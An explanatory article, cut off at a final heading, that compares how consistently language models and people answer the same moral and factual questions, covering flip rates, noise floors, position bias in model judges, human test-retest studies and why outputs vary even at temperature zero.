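# How consistent language models' judgments are, compared with people's

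## What consistency means and how it is measured

Judgments are consistent when the same question gets the same answer each time and changes that shouldn't matter don't affect it. Psychologists test people's consistency by asking them the same question twice. Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word of a passage. Whether they judge moral and factual questions more consistently than people do depends on the kind of consistency being measured, because a person or model can be consistent in one way and not in another.

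Somebody who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly usually asks once, so they never find out whether another phrasing would have brought the opposite verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) points out that the model judges the dilemma as the user presents it and cannot investigate what the user left out. The other large use is grading and classifying. Companies and researchers have models score essays, rank other models' answers, or sort complaints by urgency, and a model in this role is called a model judge. If an essay passes on one run and fails on the next, the student's grade depends partly on luck.

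### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no" as a reply, the probabilities the model computes for those two words are the answer probabilities. If they are 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", asking the question a hundred times will produce about ninety yeses. When the model writes an explanation before its verdict, each word drawn changes the probabilities of what follows, so the practical way to estimate the answer probabilities is to run the prompt many times and count the verdicts.

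A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 between two words becomes 0.988 to 0.012 at temperature 0.5, and 0.75 to 0.25 at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1, and the same prompt should always yield the same answer.

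Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's judgments fully repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four model judges ten times each at temperature zero on a commercial cloud service. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on between 0.13% and 9.7% of items, depending on the judge and the test. The suspected causes are small rounding differences that depend on which other requests the servers are processing, though Ayyagari did not test them.

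Talking to a model does not change its trained weights, so an earlier conversation can affect a later one only if the software copies material from it into the new prompt, as some chat products do with notes on their users. Researchers who query a model directly can rule this out, which makes their repeated runs close to independent draws, unlike repeated interviews with one person.

### Four kinds of consistency

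Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed the research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency; some definitions contradict one another. Asking what changed between the two answers being compared clears up much of the confusion. For example, a user might write "Was it wrong of me to read my partner's messages?" and offer the options "wrong" and "acceptable".

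Consistency across repetitions, or repeat consistency, is whether a model gives the same verdict when the user sends the same prompt again. Any change comes from random sampling or from the system that runs the model. Consistency across wordings is whether the verdict stays the same when the user rephrases the question without changing its meaning, for example as "Did I do something wrong when I looked through my partner's texts?" Consistency across orders and formats is whether the verdict stays the same when the user keeps the wording but puts "acceptable" before "wrong", labels the options A and B, or drops the options and lets the model write freely.

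The fourth kind of consistency is between answers to different questions. If a model condemns reading a partner's messages but agrees that couples have no right to privacy from each other, its answers are hard to reconcile, even if it repeats each one every time it is asked. The review by Novikova and colleagues gives formal terms for some of these requirements. A judge that ranks A above B and B above C should also rank A above C (transitivity), and it should give opposite answers to a statement and its denial. But the standard is looser here than for reworded questions. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a person who opposes euthanasia morally but would not forbid it by law. A crude score would count that person as inconsistent, even though the position is coherent.

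### Random variation and systematic shift

A model that always picked whichever option came second would give the same verdict every time a prompt was repeated, and the opposite verdict every time the options were swapped. Its repeat consistency would be perfect, but its verdicts would be worthless because they would depend only on the order of the options.

A model judge can agree with itself across runs and still be biased by the order in which it sees the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed judges pairs of answers in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position. The small model Qwen 3 8B had both the highest self-agreement in the study, 0.992 out of 1, and the highest position bias, 0.192. That bias means one position won about 69% of the time,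 compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

A majority vote over fifteen runs will usually correct random variation, because it averages out. Detecting a systematic shift requires running both orders, because the shift persists however many times the same order is repeated. This swap test dates back to at least 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported the percentage of cases in which a judge's result stayed the same after two answers switched places. It found that most judges tended to favour the first position.

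Counting how often the changes favour each position separates the two faults further. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a swap test on machine-written summaries, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-sensitive results. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, in one it chose whichever came first, and the other 113 followed no clean pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such results, 68 favouring the second position and 38 the first, which is much closer to random variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the steadiest of the judges that Ayyagari ran repeatedly, with the 0.13% quoted above. The tasks differ, so the figures don't combine into one score, but they show that repetition alone would have revealed little of Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the second position.

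A shift in judgment can also be systematic in each case without favouring one direction overall. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports two studies in which a model compared statements in pairs. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. The model leaned measurably towards the second-listed statement in the first study, but its average lean was close to zero in the second, a difference that the flip rates alone don't show.

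### The measures

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which is the number of cases in which the answer changes divided by the number of cases compared. With more than two runs, Ayyagari takes every pair of runs for an item (45 pairs for ten runs), computes the share of pairs in which the answers differ, and averages that share over the items.

If one knows the answer probabilities, the expected flip rate between two runs follows directly. Two independent runs both give answer 1 with probability p₁², both give answer 2 with probability p₂², and so on. The chance that they disagree is whatever remains:

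D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, D is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, so a model that gives one answer 90% of the time will contradict itself in nearly one in five pairs of runs. *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) notes that ecologists use the same quantity, called the Gini-Simpson index, to describe the diversity of an ecosystem. D depends heavily on temperature. The same model would disagree with itself about 2% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 38% at temperature 2. For this reason, Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling at high temperature may exaggerate inconsistency. The number of options also matters, since D cannot exceed 50% with two answers but can reach 80% with five.

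Some studies instead count the share of cases in which the answer *ever* changes. This share grows with the number of runs even when the model stays the same. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, two runs differ 18% of the time, three runs include both answers 27% of the time, and ten runs include both 65% of the time. The share also grows with the number of rewordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that up to 47% of paraphrase sets held conflicting answers, but this figure depends on how many paraphrases each set contained, so it cannot be compared directly with a flip rate between two prompts.

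The share of runs that give the most common answer has the opposite defect and overstates the model's consistency. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that this share is too high on average in small samples, because which answer comes out most common depends partly on chance. If a model is split evenly between two answers and is run three times, one answer must appear at least twice. The average share for the most common answer is then 75%, although the true figure is 50%. The share of agreeing pairs does not have this bias. Its average is the sum of the answers' squared probabilities (p₁² + p₂² + …), which is 50% here, however few runs there are.

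Normalized entropy expresses how widely the answers spread over the options:

NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Here K is the number of possible answers, and an answer that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 when every run gives the same answer and 1 when all K answers are equally common. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva computed it from 15 runs per dilemma at temperature 0.4, with five possible verdicts. A single different verdict among the fifteen gives about 0.15, so even small values mean noticeable variation between runs. Like D, the measure depends on the number of possible answers. A 90-to-10 split scores 0.47 with two options and 0.20 with five.

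Raw agreement can mislead when one answer dominates. If a judge says "acceptable" in 90% of cases on each of two runs, and does so at random, the runs will agree on 82% of cases anyway. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. An observed agreement of 88% in this example gives (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.33, which is a poor result hiding behind a good-looking percentage. Kappa serves equally well for two runs of one judge or for a model against a person, but the two percentages behind it must cover the same cases. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human verdicts at a rate of 0.849 on a common test for judges while its kappa was only 0.511, and they put the gap down to chance. Chance cannot account for all of it. With three equally common verdicts, the formula would turn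 0.849 into 0.77. Their raw rate leaves out the cases in which the human verdict was a tie, and it seems likely that the kappa includes them.

Ratings on a scale, such as "how wrong was this, from 1 to 7", need another tool. Studies of people mostly use the test-retest correlation, which compares ratings x from one occasion with ratings y of the same items later:

r = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) × sd(y))

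The numerator is the covariance, which measures how much the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 when the second set is an increasing linear function of the first. A person who rates every act one point more harshly the second time therefore has a correlation of 1, but also a flip rate of 100%, because every rating changed. This is why a human correlation of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a model flip rate of 10%.

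None of these formulas includes the right answer, so they measure consistency but not validity, which is the degree to which a judgment tracks what it should track. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) check a model judge's consistency before its validity. They first test whether its scores hold steady when typing errors, line breaks or synonyms are introduced into the prompt, and they compare the judge with human raters only if it passes.

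### The noise floor

If a model sometimes changes its answer to an identical prompt, a different answer after a rewording may not be due to the rewording. The share of answers that change when the prompt stays the same, or the flip rate, is the noise floor. A change to the prompt has an effect only to the extent that it raises the flip rate above this floor. In an invented example, a model judges ten moral cases three times. The prompt lists "wrong" first in runs 1 and 2 and "acceptable" first in run 3. The flips between runs 1 and 2 give the noise floor, which can be compared with the flips between runs 1 and 3.

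| Case | Run 1 | Run 2, same prompt | Run 3, options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
| 3 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 4 | wrong | acceptable | acceptable |
| 5 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
| 7 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
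| 10 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only on case 4, so the noise floor is 10%. Runs 1 and 3 differ on cases 2, 4, 6 and 9, a flip rate of 40%. The answer to case 4 had already changed in run 2, so the flip rate is 30% with run 2 as the baseline. The average of the two rates, 35%, is the fairer comparison with the 10% noise floor. Kappa is 0.80 between runs 1 and 2 but 0.29 between runs 1 and 3. In cases 2, 6 and 9 the model always chose whichever option came first, which looks like an order effect rather than noise. Ten cases are far too few to settle anything, and a real study would need hundreds.

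*JEV versus LLMs* measured its noise floor by sending 493 identical requests a second time. The winner was the same in 98.6% of cases, which gives a noise floor of 1.4%, well below the 8.8% and 8.5% after a swap. The same kind of comparison can be made for free text, but answers rarely match word for word, so researchers score similarity of meaning instead. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew 20 responses per prompt from each of 42 models. Average similarity was 0.821 among responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to a prompt and responses to its paraphrases, so most of the variation was present even when the wording of the prompt stayed the same.

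An edit's effect can be compared with noise only if flips are counted the same way for both. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unchanged dilemma three times and took as the noise floor the share of dilemmas in which the three verdicts were not all identical, which averaged 8.3%. For edited dilemmas, they instead compared one verdict with the majority verdict of the three original runs. By that measure trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, and they concluded that such edits have hardly more effect than noise. But three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than one further run is to differ from their majority. For a dilemma that wavers between two verdicts, counting noise the way they counted edits works out to a noise floor between one third and two thirds of theirs, or about 2.8% to 5.5%. Trivial edits therefore probably do have a small effect. Retelling a dilemma from another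 point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, which is well above the noise floor by either count.

The other way to deal with noise is to set the temperature to zero. *Same Question, Different Answers* does this to attribute changed answers to the rewording rather than to random sampling. It removes most of the randomness, but Ayyagari's results suggest that some may remain, so it would be rash to assume there is none without running the same prompt twice to check.

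### What a fair comparison with people requires

The comparison has to be between one person and one model. If a hundred people each answer once and disagree, their disagreement doesn't show whether any of them would repeat their own answer. A majority verdict, on the other hand, can make people look more consistent than they are. If each of those hundred people had a 0.7 probability of answering "wrong" on any occasion, each would give different answers on two occasions 42% of the time, yet the majority would answer "wrong" practically every time. Moore and colleagues avoided both problems by computing each participant's consistency across a set of related questions or paraphrases, and only then averaging over people. The person and the model also have to be scored on the same items. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), the models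 labelled all 4,407 statements and each person only 50, so for a direct comparison the study scored the model on the same 50.

People and models should also answer on the same scale and under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems against human abilities, asks for identical instructions, response format and access to tools. Moore and colleagues used the models' answer probabilities, but could only count a person's answer as 0 or 1. Suppose a model and a person each have a 60% chance of answering "yes" to each of two paraphrases. The model scores as perfectly consistent because its probabilities are the same both times. The person has to choose "yes" or "no" each time, and will give two different answers 48% of the time. This measure favours the model, and a fair comparison would draw actual answers from the model and count those.

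The time between tests is the hardest condition to match. A researcher can rerun a model within seconds, while studies of people usually leave a gap, and over weeks a person may learn something or sincerely change their mind. If the gap is short, people who remember their first answers may repeat them to seem consistent, which inflates their scores, whereas a model in a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to recall. Waiting longer to retest the model doesn't make the comparison equal either, because providers update models under the same name, sometimes without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues caution, and the second test may then measure a different model. A study can report both gaps, record the model's version, and ask participants whether they remember their first answers, then group those who do separately.

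## How steady human judgments are

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested people roughly the way a researcher tests a model by running a prompt twice. They asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which one person's death would save several others. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and give the organs to five dying patients. In another, a bystander could push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car. Participants rated whether the character should do it, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". They rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would remember the first reading.

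Nearly half of the ratings (49%) changed, by an average of 1.93 points. Of all ratings, 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person now favoured the opposite course, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. In the other 24% or so, people kept their verdict but changed its strength. The crossings were large, averaging 3.56 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart. More than half of participants (54%) crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, but only about 5% did so on three or more.

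The test-retest correlation averaged 0.66 across the dilemmas, but it's a poor guide to how often people changed their answers. The transplant dilemma had the fewest changed ratings (30%) and the fewest crossings (8%), yet its correlation was only 0.61. In a dilemma where a mother can smother her crying baby to save herself and her neighbours from soldiers, 51% of ratings changed, but the correlation was 0.74. The transplant correlation was probably low because most people rated the surgeon's act similarly, and when ratings are close together, a few changes can alter their order.

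An earlier study also found 0.66, using a different method. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) asked 122 adults for yes-or-no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. They then correlated each person's average answer in the first session with their average in the second. Someone who changed one verdict from yes to no and another from no to yes would have the same average both times and would count as perfectly steady. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat their result as a replication, but single answers in the earlier study may well have been less steady than 0.66 suggests.

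### Whether people changed their minds for reasons

A person who changes a rating because they came across a good argument during the week isn't inconsistent in any way that matters. To find out how often this happened, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third session after another 6 to 8 days and analysed the answers of 241 of them. Judgments were a little steadier between the second and third sessions, with 43% of ratings changing, 12% crossing the midpoint, and the correlation rising to 0.74.

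The odds of a rating changing were about three times as high if it had already changed once, and nearly five times as high for reversals of the verdict. If people had changed their minds for reasons, the new verdicts should have lasted. We would expect this pattern if many participants were undecided about particular dilemmas and their answers varied from day to day.

A master's thesis on the same experiment, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), also related the changes in ratings between the first two sessions to the changes between the last two. The slope was −0.39, which suggests that ratings that had risen tended to fall back. If each rating were a fixed opinion plus a fresh random error, the slope would be −0.5, because an error in the middle rating pushes the two changes in opposite directions. If every change of opinion lasted, the slope would be 0. On this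 simple model, a slope of −0.39 would mean that nearly four fifths of the variation in people's changes was temporary noise.

Participants' own reports are consistent with this. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked, 16.2% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one. These people made 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two sessions, almost exactly their share of the sample, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking didn't predict who would change a rating either.

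The evidence isn't conclusive, since people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also acknowledge that participants in an online survey may not take outlandish dilemmas as seriously as real ones. If so, the study overstates how unsteady people's judgments are when something is at stake.

### Longer gaps

If people's moral opinions drifted, their answers should change more when the gap between sessions is longer. Rehren compared the dilemmas with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how much they agree with short statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." The ranges in the table span the results for the questionnaire's five topics: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

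| What people judged | Gap | Test-retest correlation | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dilemmas, first to second session | 6–8 days | 0.66 | 14% |
| Six dilemmas, second to third session | 6–8 days | 0.74 | 12% |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 30 days | 0.46–0.75 | no figure |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 | no figure |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 | 10–15% |
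| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 | 13–20% |

People reversed about as many judgments after a year as after a week. The comparison is loose because the questions and participants differ between rows, but it fits the idea that most of the instability already appears from one day to the next. Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were no less stable than answers to the questionnaire, although Rehren had expected them to be. This suggests that the dilemmas are not unusually hard to judge consistently.

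Retest correlations vary more widely across other instruments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong quote 0.44 for the Moral Judgment Interview and 0.72 for the short form of the Sociomoral Reflection Measure, both of which score people's level of moral reasoning. Psychologists often regard 0.70 as adequate, but that threshold is only a convention and doesn't measure how many people would reverse a given verdict.

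### One patient or the other

Most tests of language models ask for one of a few fixed answers, so studies in which people choose between two options offer a closer comparison. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had already waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients between left and right, so people were unlikely to recognise a repeated pair. Because the patients switched sides, any tendency to favour one side of the screen also counts as instability.

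Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of occasions on which a person made their own more common choice. It averaged at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everybody agreed, and 86% to 88% for three controversial ones. The remaining 12% to 14% is not a flip rate, since somebody who departs from the usual choice 20% of the time gives conflicting answers in 32% of pairs of occasions. Averaged over people, the flip rate is

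F = 2[m(1 − m) − v]

where m is the average share of occasions on which people make their usual choice, and v is the variance of that share from person to person. For one controversial pair the mean was 0.864 and the standard deviation 0.144, which gives a flip rate of 19%. The other two controversial pairs come out at 17% and 20%, and the three easy ones at between 1% and 2%. These figures are slightly too low because each person saw each pair at most twenty times.

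In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured one patient and the eighth favoured the other. Some people saw each pair only six times, so this measure makes them look steadier than they were.

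Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of this inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1 in one controversial case. They also used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature. People were least consistent when their own weights rated the two patients nearly equal. Some may have been indifferent between the two. In that case, choosing differently on different days needn't conflict with their principles, though it would matter a great deal to the patients.

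In the controversial pair with the 19% flip rate, participants overall chose one patient 52.9% of the time. Two answers from different people would therefore conflict about half the time, more than twice as often as two answers from the same person.

Boerstler and colleagues used another method, which makes the difference between people's agreement with themselves and with each other look smaller. They trained statistical models on people's choices and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. But for the comparison between people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions, which makes those models more precise and raises their agreement. Even simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule reached only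 88.6% agreement from session to session. Direct counts of how often people make the same choice when they see a pair again are therefore better evidence.

### Order and framing

People's judgments also shift systematically with the order and wording of the questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers resist such shifts better than other academics and people outside universities. All three groups showed order effects of similar size. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that for one type of dilemma, 54% of philosophers gave a particular response in one order and 73% in the other. Among those with a PhD in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

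In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics under conditions meant to help the philosophers judge more consistently. The study used versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. In one version, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In another, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a hiker in front of it. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

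People judged flipping the switch more harshly when it came after a more disturbing case (an average rating of 4.2) than when it came first (3.2), a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average rating for pushing the hiker hardly changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned pushing apparently adjusted their rating of the switch to match. When pushing came first, 45% rated the two acts as equally bad or good, compared with 24% when the switch came first. The order effect was about as large among philosophers as among other academics.

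The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. When the options gave the number who would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they gave the number who would be saved, only 32% did, although the outcomes were identical. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman imposed a 15-second delay on half of the participants and asked them to consider how they would respond if the case were described differently. These people took nearly twice as long to answer, but the order and framing effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or who reported having held a stable opinion beforehand.

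One result from the 2012 experiment did not replicate. The order of the dilemmas had also affected how many philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In 2012, endorsement was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In the follow-up it was 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance. Only 66 philosophers took the version closest to the original, too few to rule out an effect of the original size. Order clearly affects judgments about cases, but it is still unclear whether it also affects the principles people endorse.

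Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that these shifts are mistakes. Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it appears. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should produce the same framing effect in the second disaster scenario a person sees. Preferences instead moved closer to an even split the second time. There is little dispute about the order effects themselves. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed them. Other irrelevant factors also influence philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' verdicts depend on whether they or somebody else would be acting. The effect was about as strong as in other people, but in the opposite direction.

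Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, so they show only the minimum share who would change their answer. If 79% of one group and 32% of a similar group choose the gamble, at least 47% of people would answer differently under the two wordings, and more would if some switch in the opposite direction. That minimum is well over twice the flip rate for controversial kidney choices. But switching from lives saved to lives lost changes the emphasis as well as the words, so it is a bigger change than the plain paraphrases on which Moore and colleagues also tested people.

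### Factual and professional judgment

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe noise audits, in which many professionals judge the same cases independently. When an insurance company ran one, two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55% of the average of their two quotes. Its executives had expected about 10%. The 55% figure measures disagreement between people. An audit in which each person judges each case once cannot isolate occasion noise, the book's term for one person's variation from one occasion to another.

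In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced software professionals estimate how long sixty programming tasks would take. Over three months, the professionals unknowingly estimated six of the tasks twice. A person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71% on average, with a correlation of 0.7. The study was small, but it concerned work the participants did for a living.

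Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, found a use for such variation. They put eight factual questions to 428 people, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked unexpectedly for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. To see why, suppose that both guesses have the same mean squared error M, and that the product of their two errors averages C. The mean squared error of their average is then

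E = (M + C) / 2

Averaging a person's two guesses gains nothing if both have exactly the same error, and halves the squared error if the errors are unrelated. Two guesses by one person fall in between, because they draw on much the same knowledge and misconceptions. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, an immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a second guess three weeks later gave about a third, perhaps because people had forgotten their first answer. Participants were asked for a different guess the second time, so the experiment can't show how often they would have repeated themselves.

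### Which figures can serve as a yardstick

The kidney choices give the most useful human figures for repeated questions with two options. A fair test would show a model the same pairs of patients, reshuffle the order of the patients and their features each time, and draw one answer per run. The model's flip rate could then be compared with people's, which is roughly 20% on the controversial pairs and 1% to 2% on the easy ones. The mix of easy and controversial pairs has to match, because a model only as steady as people could look ten times as steady if it were tested on easy pairs and they were tested on controversial ones.

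The 14% from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't belong in that comparison. It measures midpoint crossings on a seven-point scale, where undecided people can answer "Neither", rather than flips between two options. If the people who moved onto or off the midpoint had had to choose a side both times, some would have given opposite answers, so a yes-or-no version of the study would probably have produced a flip rate above 14%. A model that moves from 6 to 5 has changed its rating but not its verdict, and the human figure for rating changes of any size is 49%. The 14% would be usable if the model were given the same scale and its crossings were counted in the same way.

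The correlation of 0.66 is harder to compare with a model's consistency. It measures how well people kept their positions relative to one another when they rated the same dilemma twice, and a single model has no group to be ranked in. Researchers can instead correlate a model's two sets of ratings across dilemmas, but that correlation measures something else, because it depends on how much the dilemmas differ from one another.

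In the studies of order effects, people carried their judgment of one dilemma over to the next, which a model cannot do if each dilemma arrives in a fresh conversation. A matching test would put both dilemmas in the same conversation, and swapping two options within one question would not be a substitute. The disaster problem is easier to adapt for models, because a researcher can run each of its two wordings many times and compare how often the model chooses the gamble. But the model's training text probably contains the original problem and explanations of the trick, so new scenarios would make a better test.

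## Asking a model the same question again

An identical prompt can get different answers mainly because a random draw selects each word. If a user asks about reading a partner's messages, a model's explanation that happens to open with the partner's right to privacy may lead to a harsher verdict than one that opens with the user's suspicions. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, but the model judges in Ayyagari's study still gave contradictory answers on up to 9.7% of items.

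### Why answers vary at temperature zero

In 2023 researchers still disagreed about the cause. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) lists several hypotheses, including rounding errors and unreliable calculations on graphics chips. The most convincing explanation so far is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

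Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes many long sums for every word it writes.

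Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software may divide up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model computes. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one has the higher probability.

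Thinking Machines Lab argues that the texts vary because the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch size. Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish their work, but the lab argues that the operations for which this would matter hardly ever occur when a model generates text. To test its explanation, it sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

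That is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, at least on this system. The fix slows jobs down. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for people who run their own servers.

Two texts can differ without disagreeing. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, for example, because Queens is part of New York City. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured consistency of text and consistency of answers separately. They ran five models ten times at temperature zero on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On puzzles about the order of three objects, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but exactly the same text for only 36.8%.

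GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for only 50% of college mathematics questions. It got 44% right in every run and another 44% right in only some runs. These are older models, and the figures are not flip rates, because ten runs give an answer more chances to change than two. But they show that a supposedly deterministic setting can be far from repeatable. When Atil and colleagues ran the small model Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its answers didn't vary at all.

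### Early differences in long answers

The models in that study were less consistent when their answers were longer. Each additional word is another chance for a near tie, and once two runs differ by a word, the model computes all later probabilities from different texts. The problem is greatest for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size, it was 1.71 points. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 almost eliminated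 the variation in both.

In one example, two set-ups produced identical text until one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The first chose "know" and the second chose "have", so the texts diverged. A rounding effect of that size could reverse a 53-to-47 split between two words, but not a 55-to-45 split. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, likewise attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few items on which a model gives two options almost equal probability.

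Two chains of reasoning can also diverge and still reach the same conclusion, so we can't infer from results in mathematics how often a moral verdict would change. Users can't always set the temperature either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't offer the setting, and ran the model three times on 43 software requirements to see how much its results varied. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid tests stayed the same for only 33 of the requirements.

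### New models under old names

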